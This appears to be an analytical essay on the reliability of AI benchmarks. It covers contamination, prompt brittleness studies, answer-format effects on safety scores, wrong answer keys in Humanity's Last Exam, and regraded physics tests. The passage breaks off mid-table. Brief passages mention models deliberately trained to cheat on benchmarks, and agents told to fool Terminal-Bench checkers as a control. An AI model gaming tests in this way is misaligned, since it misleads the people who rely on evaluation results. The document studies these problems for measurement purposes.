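Hasan and colleagues built these models to cheat, and their experiment is not evidence that any company has done so. Such a model would be easy to catch because it fails on new questions. Accidental contamination is harder to detect, because a capable model trained on some of the test items also does well on new questions, and its score may be only a few points too high. Liang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they had a limited understanding of how much contamination affected the 30 models they tested, and they published the evidence they had.

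A broad public benchmark is not much harder to cheat on than a narrow one, even though it covers more tasks, because a developer can download ten public test sets almost as easily as one. BART's weakness showed on the scenario it had not been trained on. Hasan and colleagues therefore recommend using private or regularly changing tests alongside the public ones. Private tests defeat part of HELM's purpose, because outsiders can't check scores on items they can't read.

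### HELM's later versions

HELM grew into a set of software tools for building benchmarks. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists versions for medical tasks, reasoning about tables, models that produce images, and models that interpret images or sound. The two main leaderboards for language models became HELM Capabilities and HELM Safety.

Some newer leaderboards have returned to averaging scores. In September 2025, Stanford CRFM published one that tests how well models handle very long texts. It averages five scores, including the accuracy of answers about documents and the word overlap between a model's summary of a novel and a human one. Scores ranged from 35% to 70% on one of the question-answering tasks but only from 11% to 18% on the summaries, so the summaries had little effect on the average. The model with the best summaries, Llama 4 Scout, came eighth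 out of 11 overall. Mean win rate had avoided this problem of mixed units, but with an average, adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores.

HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers will still fix significant bugs when they have time, and the code and existing results will stay online, but the leaderboards will receive no new evaluations. Some scenarios may stop working as companies change their systems and retire old models. Anyone who wants to compare a newer model with those on HELM's leaderboards now has to run and pay for the tests.

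## Brittlebench and the dispute over reworded questions

HELM gave every model the same standard prompt, although its creators knew that small changes to a prompt could change a score a lot. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much a score can change when a prompt keeps its wording but its layout varies, meaning its separators, capital letters, spacing and option labels. "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE:", and "(A)" might become "[A]". The researchers tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks and calculated the spread, which is the accuracy with the best layout minus the accuracy with the worst.

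The largest of several hundred spreads was 76 points, on one task with Meta's LLaMA 2 13B, so the median of 7.5 points is a better guide to what a tester should expect. When the researchers searched among 320 layouts for GPT-3.5, they found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, more worked examples and extra training to follow instructions did not remove the problem.

Testers can't solve the problem by agreeing on one good layout either, because a layout that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA 2 13B or LLaMA 2 70B beat the other by at least 2 points, there was a 14% chance that the losing model would win by at least 2 points with a different layout.

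Sclar and colleagues scored most of these results by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the allowed answers. They also checked whether the response began with the exact official answer, which produced even larger spreads. Both methods can mark a good answer as wrong, which later became central to the dispute over how brittle models are.

### How Brittlebench alters a question

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, studied a much wider range of changes. Most of them worked at Meta. Brittlebench has no questions of its own. It is a program that takes the items of an existing benchmark and applies 15 perturbations, which fall into four groups:

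| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level | typos, extra spaces between words or around punctuation, split words, merged words, missing short words such as "of" |
| Padding | five spaces, quotation marks or new lines at each end of the prompt |
| Added text | a persona for the model, an emotional phrase, an explanatory restatement |
| Paraphrase | new vocabulary, new sentence structure, or a free rewrite, all written by GPT-4o |

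The researchers applied these to eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), ARC (school science), MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two, GSM8K and HumanEval (writing short programs), require written answers. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, three Qwen 3 models and three Llama models. The study took more than 1,800 runs, and the open models used about 300 GPU hours.

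The researchers checked whether the four word-level changes most likely to break a question had left its answer intact. GPT-5 compared 2,400 altered questions with the originals and judged that 99.8% still contained everything needed to reach the official answer. Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. In some of the five failures, the program had split a phrase such as "greater than" or deleted a small word that linked two quantities.

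An altered question can still be answerable but much harder to read. By default, Brittlebench gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, a far higher rate than most people's. Romanou and colleagues report no human accuracy on the altered questions, so we can't tell how much people's scores would fall.

### Separating hard items from unstable ones

A model's results vary partly because some items are harder than others, and partly because it succeeds on some versions of an item and fails on others. Romanou and colleagues separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

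total variance = item part + prompt part

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the item and P is the version of the prompt. The item part is the variance, across items, of the share of versions that the model answers correctly. The prompt part is the variance of Y across the versions of each item, averaged over the items.

Suppose a model answers four items correctly in 100%, 100%, 60% and 0% of their versions. Its average accuracy is 65%, so the item part is

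(0.35² + 0.35² + 0.05² + 0.65²) / 4 = 0.1675.

The variance within an item is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of versions answered correctly. This is 0.24 for the third item and 0 for the others, so the prompt part is 0.24/4 = 0.06. The total variance is 0.2275, and the prompt part is 26% of that. Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score.

Now suppose a better model solves the fourth item in every version and does the same as before on the other three:

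| | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Versions answered correctly, by item | 100%, 100%, 60%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 60%, 100% |
| Average accuracy | 65% | 90% |
| Item part | 0.1675 | 0.03 |
| Prompt part | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Brittleness score | 26% | 67% |

The better model is no more sensitive to wording, but its brittleness score is more than twice as high. As a benchmark saturates, there are no longer any items that a model always fails. The items then differ less in difficulty, so the same amount of instability makes up a larger share of the total. A high brittleness score therefore doesn't by itself show that a model handles rewording badly.

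In the study, differences in the prompt accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. Their share exceeded half on MMLU and GPQA, which the researchers attribute to saturation.

Saturation is a more convincing explanation for MMLU than for GPQA, which is much harder. Guessing can also make the prompt account for a large share of the variance. If a model guesses at random on every version of every four-option item, it answers each item correctly about 25% of the time. The item part of the variance is then close to zero, and the prompt part is close to 0.19, which is nearly all of the variance. The smaller models may have been guessing at many of GPQA's questions.

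Chance has a similar effect. The researchers ran each version only once, so they could not tell whether a model failed because of the wording or would have failed some of the time anyway. Repeated runs would separate the two causes. In the example, a model with a 60% chance of solving the third item under any wording would have the same prompt part of 0.06. Romanou and colleagues therefore describe the prompt part as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

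### How far scores fell

The table shows results for five of the eight models on the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each drop is in percentage points and is for the most damaging change in its group.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
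| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

The last column averages four worst cases, so a typical change lowered scores by less than the column shows. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points when the program scattered extra spaces through the text, but only 1.9 when it merged or split words and 0.2 when it added spaces around punctuation.

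GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, a setting that testers often use to save money. This may explain why it scored below Qwen 3 32B, a much smaller model, on the original questions, and why it was the only one of the eight models to lose more than 1.2 points to paraphrases. With more reasoning, it would probably have done better on both the original and the altered questions. The estimate of its loss from paraphrases is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points, because the loss varied so much across the six benchmarks.

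The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to about 21%, comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which had by far the lowest original accuracy of the eight models. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt cut its accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. Some other set-ups caused larger drops. Quotation marks lowered Qwen 3 8B's accuracy by 27 points when the prompt included worked examples, and certain pairs of changes lowered it by about 45 points on MMLU.

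A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This counts any change of order, even two neighbouring models swapping places. Several models were only 2 or 3 points apart to begin with, and small leads were unreliable, as they were on the MMLU leaderboards. Quotation marks and new lines changed the order most, while spaces around punctuation hardly affected it.

Asking a model to reason step by step only slightly reduced the drop in accuracy. Romanou and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and three of the most damaging word-level changes. Without written reasoning, the model's accuracy fell by 2.79 points, from 92.0% to 89.2%. With reasoning, it fell by 2.38 points, from 93.0% to 90.6%. The changes also slightly lowered the quality of the reasoning, as rated by GPT-5, which may be why reasoning helped so little.

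Some of the largest drops were on HumanEval. Word-level changes cut Qwen 3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, because the model copied split words into its programs, which then failed to run. HumanEval gives the model the beginning of a program to complete, so a split word there can be an error in the code itself, and it is doubtful that such a change should have no effect on the score.

### Whether rigid scoring is to blame

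Hua, Tang and colleagues had already argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. If a new wording makes a model write out its chosen option in full instead of giving the letter, a strict scoring program may mark the answer wrong. The model then looks sensitive to wording even though its choice has not changed.

They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each. The templates varied the wording of the instructions, the option labels and the request for an answer, but the questions stayed the same. The researchers scored the results with conventional rules and then with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. Gemini received the question, the official answer and the model's response, and judged whether the response matched the official answer in meaning.

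On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, the conventional method compared the probabilities of the answer options. Under this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point and the average accuracy was about 90%, so nearly all of the variation had come from the scoring.

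Rankings also became more consistent. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between the rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the choice of template still affected the rankings there. With only four models, though, two models trading places can change the correlation a lot.

GPT-4o mini, used as a second judge on ARC-Challenge, gave almost the same results as the first judge, and human annotators largely agreed with the first judge. This makes it less likely that a lenient judge was hiding real failures by accepting wrong answers. Strict scoring rules were not always a problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a scoring program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions gave rankings about as consistent as the judge's.

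Other work supports the idea that scoring can create differences between results. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* recounts how government testers from the US, the UK and Singapore ran GSM8K on the same model in late 2024 and got different scores. They traced the difference to how their programs extracted answers and to limits on response length. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a method that scores each answer option by the most probable of several paraphrases. In the paper's main experiments, this narrowed the score gaps on ARC by 1.5 to 2.5 points. In tests of four large open models, it also brought English and Spanish scores closer together.

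The human check by Hua and colleagues is less reassuring than their average scores. Annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all wrong, which the researchers see as evidence that templates have little effect. On the other 27%, whether the model answered correctly depended on the template, and on GPQA that share was 48%.

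Both readings have some merit, because 12 templates give a model many chances to depart from its usual result on a question. If each answer had an independent 2.6% chance of doing so, about 73% of questions would still show no change across all 12. Individual answers were therefore fairly stable on average, but a user who relied on a single answer could still get an unusual result.

### Where the two studies agree

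The results of Romanou and colleagues and Hua and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions do. Romanou and colleagues paraphrased the questions, while Hua and colleagues paraphrased the instructions around them, and in both studies average accuracy changed little for most models. The exception was GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the new wording in both studies, and Romanou and colleagues note that this may have made the questions clearer or more like text that models prefer.

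In Brittlebench, the strongest models' scores dropped most when questions had typos, missing words or stray spaces. Hua and colleagues tested none of these changes, so their results can't show that scoring caused the drops. But Brittlebench also has a strict scoring rule. The model must put its chosen letter inside a special tag, and a correct answer outside the tag earns nothing.

This rule probably explains part of the weaker models' loss of accuracy. When Llama 3.1 8B received worked examples and a prompt padded with quotation marks, its accuracy fell to 10.7%. That is about half what random guessing would have scored, so the model must often have failed to give a readable answer.

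The results for Claude Opus 4.5 also suggest that some of the lost points were formatting failures and that a smaller loss would remain under better scoring. In the main experiment, the three word-level changes used in the reasoning test lowered its accuracy by about 5 points on average. In the reasoning test, which left out questions whose answers the program could not extract, the same changes lowered it by 2.8 points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since MMLU probably had more influence on the second. Rescoring the answers to misspelt questions with a judge would be the most direct check, but neither team did this.

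### Stable averages and unstable answers

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, looked at individual questions as well as average scores. They had GPT-4.1 mini paraphrase questions from two factual tests and two mathematics tests, and rejected versions that were too similar to the original. They then used two automatic checks to remove paraphrases that had changed the meaning. One used a language model as judge, and the other used a model trained on MNLI to check that the original and the paraphrase entailed each other. They gave the remaining questions to 13 models, with settings that remove most of the randomness from the answers.

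Paraphrasing the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. But a model's most common result across the paraphrases differed from its original result on up to 23% of questions, depending on the model and test. Gains and losses largely cancelled in the average. On TruthfulQA, Qwen 3 1.7B's results differed on 23% of questions, but its overall score didn't change.

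Some of these changes would not matter to a user who only wants correct answers. On the factual tests, Faghih and colleagues classed each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and counted any move between the three as a change. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, Qwen 3 1.7B answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, yet its result changed on 22% of them. Nearly all of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

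The mathematics results are clearer because each answer is either right or wrong. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the original GSM8K questions and averaged 89.7% across all wordings. Its result varied with the wording on 15% of the questions. Using its most common result for each question, its accuracy was 93.6%, almost the same as on the originals.

Faulty paraphrases could produce this pattern without any brittleness. If one paraphrase changes a number or a condition, a good model will get that version wrong and the others right, which lowers its average but leaves its most common result unchanged. All 13 models lost between 3 and 7 points on average on GSM8K, even though they differed greatly in ability. Human annotators agreed that the meaning was exactly the same in 92% to 98% of the pairs they checked, so a few percent of the paraphrases could be faulty. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter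 checks did not change their conclusions. The pattern could also arise if the models had seen the original questions in training.

Their results also raise a question about Brittlebench. They measured an accuracy of 94.2% for Qwen 3 32B on the original GSM8K questions, while Romanou and colleagues measured 65.1%. This 29-point difference on unaltered questions is larger than most of the drops that Brittlebench recorded. It probably comes from the test set-up, such as how much reasoning the model could do or how a program extracted its answers.

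Faghih and colleagues also calculated how often a model answered a question correctly in at least one wording and how often it did so in every wording. These measures correspond to pass@k and pass^k, with wordings in place of attempts, and the second is close to HELM's robustness measure. On some tests, models answered an extra 30% of questions correctly in at least one wording. The researchers take this as a sign that models have knowledge they do not always retrieve, although lucky guesses also raise the figure.

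They tried to use this knowledge by having models paraphrase a question before answering it. The share of correct answers on a sample of SimpleQA rose for six of seven models, but mainly because the models attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, which makes it less useful for most purposes.

Larger Qwen 3 models changed their answers less often, as did models that reasoned at length before answering, but both still changed some answers.

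### What happens inside the model

Three studies from 2026 looked for the causes of prompt sensitivity inside the models. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a model that combine information from different words, by converting the output of individual heads into words. Given "The capital city of Japan is", some heads in a Llama model produced words that describe the task, such as "cities", while others produced possible answers, such as "Tokyo".

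The heads that described the task overlapped by an average of 73% between prompts that stated the task in words and prompts that illustrated it with examples. But they were more active in prompts that led to correct answers. When the researchers artificially strengthened these heads in prompts that had failed, the model answered some of those prompts correctly. This suggests that some wordings fail because they activate the right task too weakly. For example, a prompt asking who makes the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, might lead the model to name the film instead of the manufacturer, Dodge. Most of the evidence comes from 17 very simple tasks, so the explanation may not extend to long reasoning problems.

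Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared the internal states that a model reaches after reading two prompts with the same meaning. An image classifier gradually moves pictures of the same kind of object closer together as it processes them. In Llama 3.2 3B, they found the opposite for prompts, which started close together and moved further apart at each stage. For small differences, the change in the log probability of the next word is at most about

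‖gradient‖ × ‖distance between the internal states‖,

where the gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a change in the internal state. A large distance therefore allows a large change in the answer, though it does not guarantee one. Sensitivity fell when the researchers forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer. This supports their account, but making two internal states identical is almost bound to make the outputs more alike. They tested only small open models, with up to 4 billion parameters.

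Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured how combinations of words contribute to an answer. For example, "green" and "hand" together can mean a beginner, though neither word does alone. In one case, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt reversed the effect of an important combination and made the model switch from the right answer to a wrong one. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important combinations in the examples they examined changed substantially. These hidden changes may be a warning sign, but they don't harm a user who still gets the right answer.

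Across 50 open models, Qin and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger models, models with extra training to follow instructions, and models that use all their parameters for every word. Worked examples also reduced sensitivity. Brittlebench reports more mixed results for worked examples, which made Qwen 3 8B much more vulnerable to quotation marks.

These studies show that wording affects a model's internal processing, so scoring can't be the whole explanation. They provide less evidence about how often users will get a different answer, because Liu and Chu, like Qin and colleagues, mainly measured the probability of the correct next word, which can change a great deal while the final answer stays the same. Researchers are still looking for remedies, which *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) divides into methods that retrain the model and methods that leave it unchanged.

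### Answer format and safety scores

The form of the answer can also affect a model's scores on safety tests. Gringras (2026) noticed this in *Safety Under Scaffolding* while studying scaffolds, which are programs that manage a model's work, for example by splitting a task among several copies of it. One scaffold lowered safety scores by 7.3 points on average, and Gringras found that it had removed the answer options from most of the questions it passed on. Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none for a fifth.

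Gringras then gave five models the same 220 items in two formats, with and without answer options:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI factual recall | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, and the sycophancy figures measure how often models avoided it. On the three safety tests, models scored about 5 to 20 points higher without answer options. On MMLU they scored 9 points lower, which would be expected if recognising an answer is easier than recalling it.

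A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences between the two formats may come from the models, the scoring or both. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier account of the study, gave a difference of 16.2 points for BBQ. The revised difference is 4.8 points, entirely because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3%. In the main scaffold study, Gringras found that detecting refusals by keyword instead of with a judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings.

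Removing the answer options changes a question more than a typo or a paraphrase does. A multiple-choice test of sycophancy lists the flattering answer among the options, while an open-ended test requires the model to write its own answer. The two formats may therefore measure different abilities. If so, a difference between their scores is more a problem of construct validity than of brittleness.

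The choice of format still affects which model scores higher. On the sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 in multiple choice (57.1% to 42.1%), but Opus did better in the open-ended version (75.0% to 60.0%). Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6 and asks for an independent team to repeat the study. Until then, a safety score is hard to interpret unless the developer states which format produced it, and the earlier account recommends publishing scores from both.

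## Humanity's Last Exam and the problem of wrong answer keys

Rewording the questions in an old benchmark can show whether a model's answers are stable, but it is of little use for measuring progress once the best models answer nearly every question correctly. By 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, so researchers needed harder questions to measure further improvement.

### How common saturation is

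In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-only benchmarks to see how many no longer separated the best models. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but score far below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and it may separate models again when a new kind of model appears. They leave human performance out of the definition because models can all beat people and still differ from one another.

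For each benchmark, the researchers compared the best model with the fifth best:

saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference.

An index near 1 means chance could easily explain the gap. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high, and 14 of those were above 0.9.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. They replaced each benchmark's number of items with its square root, to keep the few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of items from dominating the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% on 10,000 items and the fifth best scores 88%. By the ordinary formula, the gap is about 4.5 standard errors and almost certainly real. If the 10,000 items count as only 100, the gap is 0.45 standard errors and the index is about 0.8, so the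 benchmark is classed as highly saturated. When the researchers used the true number of items instead, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The study is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for features that protect a benchmark from saturation. Benchmarks that experts put together were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test items secret made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept theirs secret, too few to rule out a useful effect. Larger test sets were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of items grows.

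The researchers list BIG-Bench Hard among the unsaturated expert-made benchmarks, even though leading models were close to perfect on many of its tasks by early 2025. Many public leaderboards omit newer models, as the researchers acknowledge, so a benchmark can look less saturated than it is.

### An exam made of questions that models failed

The best-known attempt to write harder questions is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* as a broad academic test at the limits of human knowledge. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote its questions. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

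*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, describes how the organisers chose the questions. Contributors first tested each question on several leading models. A question with an exact answer passed only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question passed only if they did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions passed, from more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve these questions and cut the number to 6,000. Organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set from those.

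The public exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, and mathematics makes up 41% of it. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers also keep a private set of questions to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones.

Scores started in single digits and rose quickly:

| When tested | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
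| Around release, early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% |
| Around release, early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% (text-only questions) |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 53% |

Different organisations produced these figures, so small differences between them mean little. The first scores were low partly because the organisers had removed the questions that models of that generation could answer. GPT-4o still got a few right because a model's answers vary between attempts, and some questions had passed the filter only because a model happened to fail them at the time.

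### Why the filter collects faulty questions

A question with a wrong official answer easily passes this kind of filter. The better a model understands the subject, the more reliably it gives the true answer, which the filter counts as a failure.

As an illustration, suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 2% have wrong answer keys, and the models solve 90% of the sound ones. Of the 980 sound questions, 98 survive. All 20 faulty ones survive too, as long as no model happens to give the same wrong answer as the key. Faulty questions then make up 20 of the 118 survivors, or 17%. In general, if f is the share of submissions that are faulty and p is the share of sound questions that models solve,

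faulty share of survivors = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)).

The problem gets worse as models improve:

| Sound questions that models solve | Sound survivors | Faulty survivors | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490 | 20 | 4% |
| 90% | 98 | 20 | 17% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 20 | 67% |

The contributors don't become any more careless from one row to the next. The filter just removes more of their good questions.

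These numbers are invented, but HLE's figures suggest something similar. If every faulty question passed the filter, an error rate of just under 3% among the 70,000 attempts would make 15% of the 13,000 questions that passed faulty. The real process was more complicated because contributors could revise a question and try again, and human reviewers were supposed to catch errors.

Phan and colleagues told the reviewers that they did not need to check a full solution if it would take more than five minutes, which is very little time for a question at the limits of a field.

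The organisers also ran a public bug bounty, which invited people to report errors. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) says that they removed every error correctly reported by 21 March 2025. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search tool, and removed those whose answers were easy to find on the web. This made the exam a better test of reasoning, but it may also have slightly increased the share of wrong answer keys, because a search is less likely to find an official answer that is wrong.

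### What the audits of the exam found

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used its own literature-searching agent and human experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reported that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

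Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that their own audits had found experts disagreeing with 15.4% of the official answers across the public exam, and with about 18% in a subset on biology, chemistry and health. They argued that such questions need several reviewers, because one expert may know of evidence that the others have missed. If a single dissenting expert had been enough to reject an answer, the rate in that subset would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam they would keep updating.

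This reply is partly persuasive, because HLE accepts questions based on unpublished research, and a correct answer to one of these can conflict with the published literature. But even the organisers' lowest figure, 15.4%, is more than twice the estimated error rate for MMLU. If that share of the answer keys is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly would score about 85%.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Most of the team worked at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are also tested on the exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, and several models attempted it eight times. In-house experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

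The 1,143 revisions are not a count of wrong keys, because many of them changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. Zhai and colleagues separately report results for the questions where they changed the question or the answer:

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
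| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall, so the changed questions must make up about 26% of the text-only exam. Most of the other models' results give nearly the same share. Some of the changes only repaired notation, so this figure too is an upper estimate of the share of wrong answer keys.

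One of the wrong answer keys concerned a technique in which a small "draft" language model proposes text and a larger "target" model accepts or rejects it. The question was what share of proposals the target accepts when both are the same model. The official answer was slightly less than 1, because computer chips round numbers differently in different operations. But the question was about the theory, in which the answer is exactly 1.

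All of the models with published results did better on the changed questions than on the revised exam as a whole. One possible explanation is that many of the faulty questions passed the original filter because of their faults and were never especially hard. Another is that Zhai and colleagues used models to help find and repair errors, which may have biased the new answers towards ones that models tend to give. They also left 689 questions as uncertain, so some faulty questions probably remain in the revised exam and lower models' scores.

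### Six physics benchmarks, regraded by physicists

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) investigated why models scored poorly on the leading physics tests when they had been helping to prove new theorems and physicists found them useful in research. The team, mostly at Yale University, had faculty members and graduate researchers examine questions in their own subfields.

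The reviewers sorted the cases into three groups. In a benchmark error, the question or its official answer was faulty. In a grader error, both were sound and the model was right, but the scoring program marked it wrong. The remaining cases were errors by the model.

| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | GPT-5.6 Sol before | GPT-5.6 Sol after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE (physics) | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
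| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

Of the 308 errors, 63% came from the benchmarks, 31% from the graders and 6% from the model. On the first four benchmarks, the experts examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. As models improve, flaws in the test will account for a larger share of their remaining failures.

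The 86 faulty HLE questions make up 43% of all 202 physics questions in the study, and the questions the experts did not examine may include more. The experts examined all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, and found 30 faulty.

Many of the faults were missing assumptions. One CritPt question required the energy of a system of magnetic particles to three decimal places but did not specify which of two standard conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. The grader errors were often simpler. On a PHYBench question about the tension in a rope, GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6) and the official answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the scoring program compared their written forms and gave no credit.

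The rise in scores needs careful interpretation because the researchers removed faulty questions from the first four benchmarks instead of repairing them. On HLE, GPT-5.6 Sol's original score of 47.3% was an average of 95.5 correct answers out of 202. If all of those had been on the 116 questions left after 86 were removed, the score would be 82%, slightly above the corrected score of 78.7%. Removing questions therefore accounts for the whole increase. The removals are fair if the experts were right about those questions, but the experts looked for faults only where the model did badly, so any question where the model's answer matched a wrong key stayed in.

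CMT-Benchmark provides better evidence. The experts examined all 50 questions, whether or not the model had passed them. They repaired 29 and removed only one, yet GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose by 26 points. The experts could see the models' responses, which may have influenced some of their decisions, but this is unlikely to explain such a large change.

The official answers to CritPt's research-level problems are secret, so the reviewers worked out their own for 56 of the 70 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against these answers before anyone had repaired a question, compared with its original 32.3% on all 70. The choice of problems can explain only a small part of this gap, because the model would have scored only about 40% on the 56 even if they had included every problem it originally got right. Most of the gap must come from the official answers, the grading or the way the two teams ran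 the model. Ansari and colleagues suspect the grading, but they can't confirm this without seeing the official answers.

Some genuine failures remained, and a few were simple. One HLE physics question required GPT-5.6 Sol to find three numbers and add them. It found the right numbers (48, 16 and 128) in all four attempts, but each time it turned them into fractions (1/48 and so on) and added those up.

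### Tasks that every agent failed

Tests of agents can go wrong in more ways, because an agent needs working software and files as well as a clear question. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined the development record of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks through the command line. No agent had honestly succeeded on 125 of the 639 scored tasks in the record.

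The researchers compared the agents' attempts with three kinds of control run. They ran the task author's own solution to see whether the checking program accepted it, and submitted an empty solution, which the program should reject. They also told agents to pass by any available means, to see whether the program could be fooled. They then sorted the 125 tasks:

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The author's solution passed, and no other fault was found | 78 |
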